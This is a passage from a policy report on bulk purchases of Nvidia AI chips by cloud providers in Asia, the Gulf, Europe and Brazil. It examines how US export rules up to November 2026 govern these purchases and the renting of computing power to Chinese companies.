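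The best-documented purchase in Indonesia is much smaller. Tan cites a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The Journal identified the buyer of the servers as the telecoms operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. This is close to what Grunewald and Aird predicted, in that an established local company ordered a few thousand GPUs and rented them out, but one order is not enough to establish a pattern.

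The largest project in Thailand belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance. The Thai government approved its investment of 842 billion baht (about $24.8 billion) in servers and other infrastructure for TikTok in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent also run public cloud services there. ByteDance's project, like Microsoft's buildings in Johor, is a foreign company's own capacity. It is evidence of demand for servers in Thailand, but it doesn't show that Thai cloud providers buy Nvidia GPUs by the thousand.

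Cloud companies mostly use Singapore for their offices. Megaspeed, Aolani and Bitdeer's AI business are based there, but Megaspeed and Aolani put their known clusters in Malaysia, as Bitdeer did with its GB200 racks. Their purchases would therefore count towards Singapore in a survey by headquarters but towards Malaysia in a survey by site. The November 2026 rule names both countries, so this distinction has little effect on whether such a company needs a licence.

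### The Gulf

The biggest announcements of 2025 came from two Gulf states, where the buyers are close to their governments. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), owns Humain, an AI company it launched in May 2025. In the UAE, the main buyer is G42, an AI company controlled by the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan.

Both plans date from President Trump's visit to the region in May 2025. G42 would lead a group of companies building a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 gigawatt, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Humain would receive hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000 Blackwells. By November 2025 Humain had raised its goal to as many as 600,000 chips in three years, some of them for data centres in the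 United States, according to *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*, an article in the Arabic business magazine Amwal.

The US government has licensed far less than this. On 19 November 2025 it approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for each company, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* defines the limit in terms of the GB300 and attaches security and reporting conditions. Humain's 35,000 chips are about 6% of 600,000.

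Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in December 2025 that the company's first shipment of chips had arrived and that he wanted everything running before the new year. By September 2026, Humain's cloud was running on B300 servers for Saudi government and business customers, according to the company, as quoted in TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026) reports that Humain was also using a cluster of AMD chips by then, so Nvidia's sales to Humain don't capture all of its buying.

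In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a further 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 GPUs. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), installation of about 6,000 B300s for Humain's cloud customers would start before the end of the year. Another 21,000 Vera Rubin GPUs would follow from mid-2027, but only if the companies reach final agreements, and 50 of their 70 megawatts are for an American client that Humain has not named. Even if all 27,000 arrive, Humain will be far short of 600,000.

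Humain is also trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from outside investors for a Saudi data-centre fund, and it wants to sign up tenants before it builds, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). One of the first tenants would be Nebius, the Dutch neocloud from the previous section, which has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts at a site in Neom from late 2027. According to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, Nebius is expected to install Nvidia systems there for its own customers. If that happens, the purchase will probably appear in the statistics as Dutch, but the chips will be in Saudi Arabia and the users could be anywhere.

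G42's campus has gone more slowly than the company's chief executive, Peng Xiao, hoped. In January 2026, he expected the first chips within two months and then 200 to 500 megawatts of new capacity every quarter, according to Ildenaro.it's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA*, an Italian summary of a Bloomberg interview. War with Iran began in February, and in March Iranian attacks damaged two AWS data centres in the UAE. Ata's *UAE receives first batch of advanced American AI chips* reports that the first batch had arrived by May, according to the UAE's ambassador to Washington, who did not say how many chips it contained.

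In September 2026, the first 200 megawatts were still due to open by the end of the year, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus, and four of them said it would probably become a network of data centres across the country. G42 said work was going to plan. By October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first 200 megawatts as almost finished. That would be 4% of the 5 gigawatts announced about a year and a half earlier. The whole campus would need about a quarter as much power as the UAE's current electricity demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

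G42's licence wouldn't fill even the first 200 megawatts. Humain plans 14 megawatts for 6,000 B300s, and at that ratio G42's 35,000 chips would use about 80 megawatts. The remaining 120 could hold chips from later licences or hardware from other owners, since OpenAI and Oracle are partners in the project. AWS has a similar arrangement in Saudi Arabia, where it plans to install and run up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs in Riyadh with Humain as its partner. That would be more than four times the number in Humain's 2025 licence, and an American company would own them.

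Abu Dhabi's Aleria appears to be a third buyer. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) describes the purchase as an expansion that includes Vera Rubin systems and a new data centre in the United States. Some of the 16,000 chips may therefore be for the United States, and Vera Rubin was barely shipping in August 2026, so it is safer to call the chips "announced" than "deployed", as the headline implies.

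### Japan, South Korea and India

Japan has the clearest example of a mid-size provider buying many GPUs for one tenant. In December 2025, the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, Tan reports. That is $80,000 per GPU, compared with $62,500 per GPU for the $500,000 server assumed earlier. If the provider's costs are similar, this contract would cover the hardware and leave about a fifth of the payment for the building, electricity, interest and profit.

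Japanese providers also buy without a Chinese tenant. SoftBank, a telecoms company, said in July 2025 that it had more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in operation, including over 4,000 Blackwells. It uses them to develop Japanese language models, and it also offers computing power to other companies. In April 2024, the Japanese government approved up to 72.5 billion yen (about $470 million) of AI computing subsidies for five companies, including the telecoms operator KDDI and the cloud provider Sakura Internet. Subsidies helped to pay, but private companies chose, bought and ran the hardware, so these purchases are more like the ones in the 2023 forecast than Humain's are.

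South Korea's plans are larger but less far along. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that the South Korean government and four companies would deploy more than 260,000 of its GPUs. The industrial groups Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai planned about 50,000 each, largely for their own manufacturing and research. Naver Cloud, a local cloud provider, planned 60,000. The government planned up to 50,000, starting with 13,000, to be installed with cloud providers including Naver, NHN and Kakao.

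The cloud providers' part of this could be over 100,000 GPUs, but those are targets spread over several years. They are also concentrated, because Naver both buys GPUs for itself and hosts them for the government. Even so, a South Korean order for 2,000 GPUs from a company like NHN would be unlikely to surprise Nvidia, which had helped to announce much bigger ones.

A government tender led Indian cloud providers to buy GPUs in bulk. Under the IndiaAI Mission, private companies offer GPUs for rent at agreed prices, and the government pays up to 40% of the cost for start-ups, researchers and other approved users. The government said in January 2025 that companies had offered 18,693 GPUs in the first round. Yotta Data Services, an Indian data-centre company, offered about half of those. The government later put the total above 38,000. These totals include AMD and Intel chips as well as Nvidia's.

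GPUs offered in a tender fall somewhere between announced and running, because the provider may already own them or may plan to buy them once users book time. The programme gives India a published list of competing private providers with a known reason to buy, which the Gulf lacks. A smaller Indian company that orders 1,500 H100s can point to the tender, and the seller can check whether it took part.

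### Europe and Brazil

European neoclouds buy more GPUs than any local provider in Southeast Asia, but many of those GPUs go to the United States. Nscale, a British neocloud, announced in October 2025 that it would supply Microsoft with about 200,000 GB300s, about 104,000 for a site in Texas and the rest for Norway, Portugal and Britain. Nebius, another European neocloud, supplies Microsoft from a data centre in New Jersey under a contract that the companies announced in September 2025 and valued at $17.4 billion or more.

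In both cases the tenant is a US company with an excellent credit rating, so lenders have little reason to worry, and Nvidia knows who will use the chips. Europe also attracts providers from elsewhere, mostly for its electricity. Bitdeer, for example, is building a 175-megawatt site in Norway. Bulk orders from European neoclouds are now ordinary, though only a few of these companies are this large, and Microsoft's commitments account for a large part of what two of them have announced.

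Brazil is on the BIS list of countries with a high risk of diversion, but the best-known Brazilian project is another data centre for TikTok. TikTok announced it in December 2025, for the north-eastern state of Ceará, with a planned investment of more than 200 billion reais. The data centre would serve one company's own products from 2027, so it doesn't help Nvidia's sales staff judge whether an order from a Brazilian cloud provider with a few thousand GPUs for rent would be normal.

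### The best-documented purchases

The following table lists the purchases above whose size or site is known, except the Indian and South Korean programmes, which combine many buyers.

| Buyer | Site | Size | Status | Who pays and who uses it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Japan | Over 10,000 GPUs | Running, July 2025 | SoftBank; its own developers and other companies | SoftBank |
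| Japanese cloud provider | Not stated | 15,000 B200s | Announced, December 2025 | Tencent, for $1.2 billion | Tan |
| Indosat | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | Running, November 2025 | INF Tech rents them | Tan |
| Megaspeed | Malaysia | Over $4.8 billion of chips in two years | Delivered | Users disputed | The Tech Portal |
| Bitdeer | Malaysia | GB200 racks, number not given | Running, January 2026 | Businesses and researchers | Bitdeer |
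| Firmus | Malaysia | Two data centres | Announced, September 2026 | Investors including Nvidia; OpenAI | The Straits Times |
| Humain (state-owned) | Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Licensed, November 2025; first shipment December 2025 | PIF; government and businesses | Pietsch, Amwal |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | About 27,000 GPUs (84 MW) | Announced, October 2026 | PIF and outside investors; cloud customers and a US client | The National |
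| G42 (state-linked) | UAE | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Licensed, November 2025; first chips in the UAE by May 2026 | G42 and US partners | Pietsch, Ata |
| Aleria | UAE and possibly the US | 16,000 GPUs | Announced, August 2026 | Not stated | CairoScene |
| Nebius | Saudi Arabia | Up to 50 MW | Preliminary agreement, October 2026 | Nebius's own customers | EnterpriseAM |
| Nscale | US and Europe | About 200,000 GB300s | Announced, October 2025 | Microsoft | Nscale |

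The sizes can't be added together, because the B300s in Humain's October plan may count towards the 35,000 chips in its licence. Megawatts convert to GPUs only roughly, because power use varies by model. Humain allows 2.3 kilowatts for each B300 and 3.3 for each Vera Rubin GPU. Buyers usually publish an exact number when they announce a purchase, but much less often when the machines are running. Humain gave the number of B300s it planned to add in October, for instance, but TelecomTV's account of its existing B300 cloud includes no number.

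### Where a bulk order would be unremarkable

Japan best fits the test set at the start, which is whether a region has several unrelated buyers of 1,000 or more GPUs every year. SoftBank's GPUs are running, Tencent's supplier has a signed contract for 15,000, and the government has supported other companies that rent out computing power. India probably passes as well, if a good share of the GPUs in its tenders exist. Europe passes if the test counts purchases by European companies, but less clearly if it counts chips located in Europe.

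Malaysia is harder to judge. Its data centres have received far more hardware than Indonesia's or Thailand's, and at least four foreign neoclouds have bought or planned to buy GPUs there. But only Megaspeed's purchases are clearly both above the threshold and delivered, and Megaspeed is under investigation. The others either haven't published a number or depend on one tenant whose contract could fall through, as Aolani's may. A Malaysian provider that ordered 2,000 GPUs in 2026 would have had plenty of data-centre space to choose from but very few precedents.

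Indonesia has one documented order of the right size and type, from a telecoms operator. In Thailand, most of the money has come from large foreign companies building for themselves. The 2023 forecast was about countries like these. This evidence suggests that bulk buying by their own cloud providers was still unusual when Nvidia halted server shipments to the region in November 2026.

The Gulf has much bigger orders, but so few buyers that a smuggler would have trouble hiding among them. Two companies account for nearly all the licensed chips, the US government approved each by name, and a third firm asking for 5,000 GPUs would attract attention in Washington as well as at Nvidia. South Korea's large orders are still mostly announcements, though Naver and the government have made the idea of such orders familiar. Brazil is further behind, since its best-known project doesn't belong to a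 cloud provider.

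## What do US export rules let these providers buy?

Until November 2026, a Malaysian-owned cloud provider could buy any number of Nvidia GPUs without a BIS licence, while a provider in Abu Dhabi had needed one for the same chips since late 2023. Approved companies in the UAE can now buy without a licence, but most companies in Malaysia need one.

### Who needed a licence from 2022 to autumn 2026

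The October 2022 controls required licences to export advanced chips to China. The published rules didn't cover Malaysia or the UAE, so a provider in either country could buy the chips without a licence, even if a Chinese company owned it.

BIS closed much of this gap a year later. Its October 2023 rule kept the licence requirement for all of China, according to National Law Review (2023), and extended it to countries on three BIS lists, D:1, D:4 and D:5. About 40 countries needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The UAE was on the D:4 list, which concerns missile technology, so a provider there needed a licence from November 2023, while Malaysia was on none of the three lists.

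The October 2023 rule also covered chips going to any other country "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. In the regulation, BIS gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating abroad. A Chinese-owned provider in Johor therefore needed a licence to buy the chips, while a Malaysian-owned one still did not. The text didn't mention Malaysian-owned providers that bought chips and rented them to Chinese companies, and BIS and the industry now disagree about what it meant for them.

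In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It introduced a worldwide licence requirement that companies would generally have had to follow from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The rule largely exempted close allies. For most other countries, including both Malaysia and the UAE, it would have capped licensed imports at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s per country for 2025 to 2027.

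Under the AI Diffusion Rule, small orders did not need a licence. WilmerHale notes that the limit was more than 24 million TPP, or over 1,500 H100s. According to JD Supra, this limit applied to each recipient per year, and sellers had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) or more. A Malaysian provider could thus have made a bulk order of 1,000 H100s every year without a licence.

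BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Malaysian-owned providers again needed no licence, but UAE providers still needed one, so G42 had to wait until November 2025 for individual approval. BIS had no replacement ready, and some companies were unsure whether the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers abroad still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In the same guidance, BIS (2026) told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

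BIS had meanwhile begun to address remote use of exported chips. When it opened the way for some H200 sales to China in January 2026, it required the Chinese buyer to screen its remote users, according to the Federal Register (2026). It also capped China's total at half the volume of the same product that went to users in the United States.

In July 2026 BIS took the UAE off the D:4 list and moved it to A:5, a group of close partners. The UAE government and approved companies can now receive advanced chips without a licence, according to the rule's abstract (BIS, 2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes the approval as specific to each company, so a company does not qualify just by being in the UAE.

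| Rules that applied | Malaysian-owned provider | UAE provider |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to November 2023 | No licence | No licence |
| From November 2023 | No licence | Licence |
| AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Licence above a yearly allowance, within a national ceiling | The same |
| From July 2026 | No licence | Approved companies: no licence. Others: licence |
| From 19 November 2026 | Licence | Approved companies: no licence. Others: licence |

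Since 19 November 2026, a provider in any of these positions may also need a licence because of its customers.

### Licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

The November 2026 rule requires a licence to export chips to the five countries, whatever the buyer intends to do with the chips. It also covers transfers within each country, so a provider in Johor needs a licence to sell its old H100s to another provider in Johor.

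This part of the rule has no minimum size. The 12 million TPP threshold applies to the other part, and BIS abolished the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders. A Thai university buying one eight-GPU server would seem to need a licence, just as a provider buying a thousand would, although a few licence exceptions remain.

The exemption for recipients with an American headquarters or parent applies only if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. The reports cover the buyers, their owners, the chips' destination, and the model, quantity, TPP and date, according to National Law Review (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts the reporting duty on the recipient, but WilmerHale, Morrison Foerster and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) all put it on the exporter or supplier.

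It is less clear whether a local provider can use the exemption by finding an American tenant. National Law Review describes the exemption as covering an American "ultimate consignee or end user". If Firmus buys GPUs for Malaysia and rents them all to OpenAI, OpenAI is the end user in the ordinary sense. But under BIS's older guidance on cloud computing, a cloud customer receives no hardware, which suggests that Firmus is the end user. A cautious supplier would probably ask for a licence.

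BIS will review applications for the five countries case by case, without presuming approval or refusal. It will consider national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's own export controls are, and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian provider with excellent records could therefore be refused a license because of its government's failures. This is probably deliberate, since BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system.

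### The UAE and the other Gulf states

Two law firms describe the rule's effect on the UAE differently. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) presents a licence requirement for the UAE as one of the rule's new measures, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved companies. According to A&O Shearman, the UAE needs a licence only to the extent that the July 2026 rule already required one.

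A&O Shearman's reading fits the history better. The November rule abolished the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement and returned to the 2023 country lists (D:1, D:4 and D:5), which no longer included the UAE. If BIS had only restored those lists, every company in the UAE, approved or not, could have bought chips without a licence. Naming the UAE separately keeps the July arrangement in place. The text is new, but a UAE company's position in December 2026 is the same as it was in August. BIS's list of countries with an unacceptable risk of diversion also leaves out the UAE.

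Approval in the UAE is narrower than the American exemption in Malaysia. BIS lists the approved companies in a supplement to its regulations, and according to Conventus Law (2026), every end user in a transaction has to be on that list. Even the UAE subsidiary of an American AI company has to apply, whereas in Malaysia such a subsidiary would qualify for the exemption because its parent is headquartered in the United States.

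Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the other Gulf states are still on the D:4 list, so providers there have needed licences since 2023. A&O Shearman explains that BIS applies a presumption of approval to D:4 countries and the UAE, meaning its officials expect to approve an application unless they find a reason not to. This gives Gulf providers an advantage over those in the five countries. On paper, a Saudi provider faces an easier test than a Malaysian one applying for the same chips. Humain still waited about six months between its announcement and its first licence.

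### How much computing power Chinese companies can rent

The other part of the rule is the worldwide requirement for data centres that give companies from D:5 countries or Macau more than 12 million TPP. It applies when the supplier has "knowledge" of such customers. TechCrunch counts 22 countries on the D:5 list, including Russia and Iran, but China is by far the most important for this market. The data centre itself can be in Norway or Japan, because the rule depends on where its customers or their parent companies have their headquarters. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) is therefore misleading when it summarises the measure as a limit on sales to data centres in arms-embargoed nations.

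The number of chips that reaches the threshold depends on the chip model. Nvidia's published peak for the H100 is about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, without the shortcuts that speed up work on data with many zeros. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, which people usually round to 16,000. At that figure, the threshold is about 750 H100s, as given earlier, or about 94 eight-GPU servers.

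The B200, one of the Blackwell chips, can do about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, measured the same way. Its TPP is therefore 4,500 × 8, or 36,000, and about 333 of them would reach the 12 million threshold. A provider would pass it with its 42nd eight-GPU server. At the 2.1 kilowatts per GPU assumed earlier, 42 servers would need about 0.7 megawatts, a tiny part of the power a modern data centre uses.

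Tencent's contract for 15,000 B200s in Japan comes to 540 million TPP, or 45 times the threshold. If the 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech used in Indonesia were B200s, they came to about seven times the threshold. Almost any bulk order of Blackwell chips is too big to rent entirely to Chinese companies without a licence, since 1,000 B200s are three times the threshold. Even fewer chips will fit under the threshold as Nvidia's newer models replace Blackwell, unless BIS raises it.

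The threshold counts only the computing power that companies from D:5 countries or Macau can use. A data centre with 20,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to a Chinese bank stays below it. If the data centre instead rents 400 to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, it may need a licence, depending on whether their access is added together. WilmerHale describes BIS as adding up the access of all the companies the rule covers, which would give 800 H100s and require a licence. National Law Review refers to access for "a company", which could mean counting each one separately. Until BIS clarifies this, a provider would be wise to add them up.

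### Linked sites, intermediaries and recommender systems

A provider can't stay below the threshold by splitting a cluster between buildings, because BIS adds up access across "linked data centers". These are sites that share resources and balance workloads as a single whole, even if only a digital network connects them. For example, 400 H100s in Johor linked to 400 in Singapore count as 800. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping the computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

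Adding a middleman doesn't do much to avoid the rule either, because it covers indirect access and computing power supplied "for" a Chinese company. For example, a Singapore start-up might rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and train a model on them for a client in Shenzhen. According to Holland & Knight, the rule covers this if the supplier has reason to know about it, and also covers customers who take part in such training or provide models to Chinese companies. That last group is very broad, because plenty of AI developers outside China have some Chinese customers. The data centre would have to find out which ones do.

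Recommender systems, by contrast, are exempt. These systems rank or suggest things such as products on a shopping site or videos in a feed. Chinese companies can use any amount of computing power for them without triggering the worldwide requirement, as long as they use it for nothing else and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software don't qualify. BIS exempts recommender systems because it believes they don't pose the same threat to national security.

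The exemption seems to suit TikTok, but it doesn't remove the other requirements. A Norwegian provider can use it to rent 5,000 GPUs to ByteDance purely for ranking TikTok videos. A Thai-owned provider doing the same would still need a licence to bring the chips into Thailand. ByteDance itself would need one to buy chips for its own Thai data centre, because of the 2023 requirement for companies with Chinese parents. It would also be hard to check that a tenant uses 5,000 general-purpose GPUs only for recommendations, because the same GPUs can train a language model.

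### Customer checks and chips already installed

BIS expects suppliers to collect and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies from D:5 countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, WilmerHale, Katten and Holland & Knight conclude that BIS will presume the supplier knew about the prohibited use. National Law Review and A&O Shearman call it only a red flag that the supplier has to resolve before it ships. Either way, a server maker has a strong reason to turn down a provider that won't discuss its tenants, though these checks may not catch one that lies about them.

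The rules still apply after the chips are delivered. The supplier must tell the buyer that switching them to a restricted use later needs BIS's permission. The data-centre operator then becomes responsible for the chips it holds, even if it had no part in importing them. A colocation provider in Malaysia that doesn't choose the tenants may therefore want to see its customers' customer lists. WilmerHale points out that data centres run by American companies aren't exempt from this part of the rule. Microsoft can bring GPUs into Johor without a licence, but may need one before renting 1,000 H100s there to a Chinese company.

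Providers that already had such customers when BIS published the rule must "obtain" a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, so applying in early February might be too late. If they miss the date, they "face future export restrictions", which in practice probably means that they won't get their next shipment. According to WilmerHale, the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift, and it doesn't define the "significant" computing power that brings a provider under this clause. A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to assume that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP.

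BIS also reviews these applications case by case, so having a Chinese tenant doesn't automatically lead to refusal. But BIS hasn't said how much computing power it would accept or for what purposes. Chips already in transit when BIS published the rule could arrive under the old terms if they were delivered within 30 days, by 19 December 2026.

### Did the ban on renting begin in 2023?

In the introduction to the rule, BIS argues that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered chips that a provider bought on behalf of a Chinese company. This includes a Chinese company that was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning that it used more than half of the computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

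On this view, a provider can need a licence even if it stays below the 12 million TPP threshold. For example, 200 H100s total only 3.2 million TPP, but BIS would expect a provider to have a licence if it bought them to rent all 200 to one Chinese company. BIS would have expected this in 2024 too.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the claim as retroactive. It says that after 2023 Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent them, and that data centres in neighbouring countries grew to serve them. BIS's earlier guidance on cloud services supported the view that renting was lawful. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deployments "significant but contestable".

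BIS has a reasonable argument where a Chinese company arranged the purchase and the local provider bought chips for nobody else, because the provider then looks like a purchasing agent. The argument is weaker for an ordinary cloud business that happened to rent 55% of its GPUs to one Chinese tenant, especially if the provider already had the chips when the tenant signed up. Few providers could have guessed from the 2023 text that the threshold was 50%.

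### The case for the rule

BIS describes the worldwide control as "a logical extension of existing controls". A Chinese company needs a licence to buy a B200 in any country, but it could run the same training job on a rented one. A rule that covers only ownership would therefore let the company get most of the benefit by renting. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that BIS treats remote access as a form of diversion, which can raise the same concerns as shipping the chips to China.

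The licences for the five countries address physical smuggling, which the worldwide control would do little to stop, because a front company that plans to send its servers to China will claim to have no Chinese tenants. A licence gives BIS a chance to examine the buyer and refuse the sale before the chips leave. BIS had no such chance in Malaysia under the 2023 rules. The evidence of a problem is also strongest for Malaysia, whose customs records don't match China's.

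The threshold is also high enough that it doesn't affect many ordinary customers. A Chinese carmaker's office in Bangkok could rent 100 H100s for its own software with little effect on its provider's position. But the threshold would stop a Chinese lab from renting a cluster of several thousand Blackwells in one place.

### Objections to the choice of countries, the cost and enforcement

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions how BIS chose the countries, the cost of the rule, and BIS's capacity to enforce it. BIS cites diversion risk for all five, but the public evidence varies widely between them. Malaysia has a large gap in its trade records, while Brazil's best-known project is a TikTok data centre. Japan is not on the list, even though one of its cloud providers signed the biggest documented contract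 with a Chinese tenant.

The Japanese example is weak support for the objection, because renting GPUs openly to Tencent is remote access, which the worldwide control covers, and doesn't suggest that anyone in Japan is smuggling. The objection is stronger for countries just outside the list, because a front company that can't get a licence in Malaysia could try a neighbour where it doesn't need one. BIS can add countries, but it would probably do so only after chips had started to disappear.

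The exemption for American companies depends on where a company has its headquarters, which is a rough guide to the risk of diversion. A reputable Malaysian telecoms operator may be a safer customer than a new American company with no track record. BIS gets monthly reports on exempt shipments, but only after the chips have shipped. The exemption also gives American providers a commercial advantage over local ones, because the American providers can promise a delivery date without waiting for an official decision.

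Much of the cost will fall on companies with no Chinese customers. Every supplier has to review the checks done by every foreign data centre it sells to, and each data centre has to check who owns its customers and, in some cases, who those customers' clients are. Katten says the rule may affect the business of owners and lenders. WilmerHale considers the threshold "notably low" and expects it to catch more companies than the Diffusion Rule's allowance would have. These checks would cost a provider with 2,000 GPUs proportionally much more than they would cost a large cloud company, which already has a compliance department.

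Enforcement is difficult because renting computing power creates no customs record. A provider can reassign GPUs within minutes, and BIS would need its logs and contracts to learn who used them. The threshold also seems to apply to each data centre or linked group, not to the Chinese customer. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, for a total of 7,000, without taking any provider past 12 million TPP. Others would have to be using at least 700 more H100s at each provider, or the Chinese company would become its primary user. This arrangement would be poor for training one large model, because the sites couldn't exchange data fast enough, but it could work well for running finished models for many users.

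BIS's legal authority is uncertain too. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill in Congress, which hasn't become law, that would have given it power over remote access. This implies that BIS thought it needed new legislation. A court might accept the licence requirement for new shipments, which resembles older controls on what buyers do with exported goods, but reject the idea that a foreign company "transfers" a chip by changing its tenant. BIS also emphasised in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it, and BIS now has to decide the licence applications.

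## How much of the demand comes from Chinese companies that rent GPUs abroad?

Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, estimates in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* that data centres outside China supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. The 2023 forecast depends instead on how much foreign providers rely on Chinese companies, which is harder to estimate.

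The world totals given earlier allow a rough check. If China had 15% of about 15 million H100e at the end of 2025, it had 2.25 million. If that is 70% of the computing power Chinese firms use, they rent another 960,000 or so abroad. The same totals leave only 750,000 H100e for all countries outside the United States, China and the European Union. Both figures could be right, because Wang's estimate is almost a year newer and Chinese firms also rent in the United States and perhaps Europe. But unless her estimate is much too high, Chinese tenants probably use a large share of the AI chips in third countries.

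### The rentals on record

INF Tech's deal in Indonesia is the best documented. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's investigation, reports that the server maker Aivres first found INF Tech as a tenant. After INF Tech signed the contract, Indosat bought 32 GB200 racks of 72 GPUs each (2,304 GPUs) for about $100 million. The racks were in Jakarta by October 2025. INF Tech, which develops AI for finance and health, says it does no military research. Indosat, an established telecoms operator, might have bought GPUs for Indonesian customers anyway, but this order doesn't show that, because the Chinese tenant came first.

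Whether Tencent's $80,000 per B200 in Japan was a high price depends on the length of the contract. Tan says Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. Over five years, Tencent's price would be only $1.83 per GPU-hour, which would leave the provider very little after the cost of the hardware. Over three years, it would be $3.04, close to the $3.19 in the earlier example of a customer who reserves every hour, so a term nearer three years seems more likely.

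ByteDance's deal with Aolani is bigger. In April 2026, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited reports that ByteDance was deploying about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through Aolani, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. Aolani reportedly had about $100 million of hardware before the deal, so it would have little business left without ByteDance.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Megaspeed has been renting about 86,000 GPUs to Alibaba and other Chinese customers, according to Business Today's *US China chip war escalates*. At the $62,500 per GPU assumed earlier, Megaspeed's $4.8 billion would buy about 77,000, so if the estimate is right, almost everything it bought was for Chinese tenants.

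Smaller deals have become public through the loans meant to finance them. PaleBlueDot AI, a US neocloud, borrowed $255 million for chips in Japan that the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu will use, according to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*. GMI Cloud, an Nvidia partner, was seeking $300 million for chips in Thailand that would serve Tencent. ByteDance has also rented Nvidia chips from the American company Oracle, according to Kasanmascheff's *Nvidia B300 Chip Exporters Have to Find New Buyers*.

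| Tenant | Provider and site | GPUs | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | 2,304 | About $100 million of hardware | Tom's Hardware |
| Tencent | Japanese provider, site not stated | About 15,000 | $1.2 billion contract | Tan |
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | About 36,000, not all confirmed as installed | More than $2.5 billion | House Select Committee on the CCP |
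| Alibaba and others | Megaspeed, mainly Malaysia | About 86,000 (estimate) | Not stated | Business Today |
| Xiaohongshu | PaleBlueDot AI, Japan | Perhaps 4,000, judging by the loan | $255 million loan | The Business Times |
| Tencent | GMI Cloud, Thailand | Perhaps 4,800, judging by the loan | $300 million loan, not agreed | The Business Times |

The first four rows total about 139,000 GPUs. Even if all were B200s, at about 2.25 H100e each, they would supply 313,000 H100e, a third of the 960,000 calculated above. Either Chinese firms rent far more GPUs than reporters have found, or the 30% estimate is too high.

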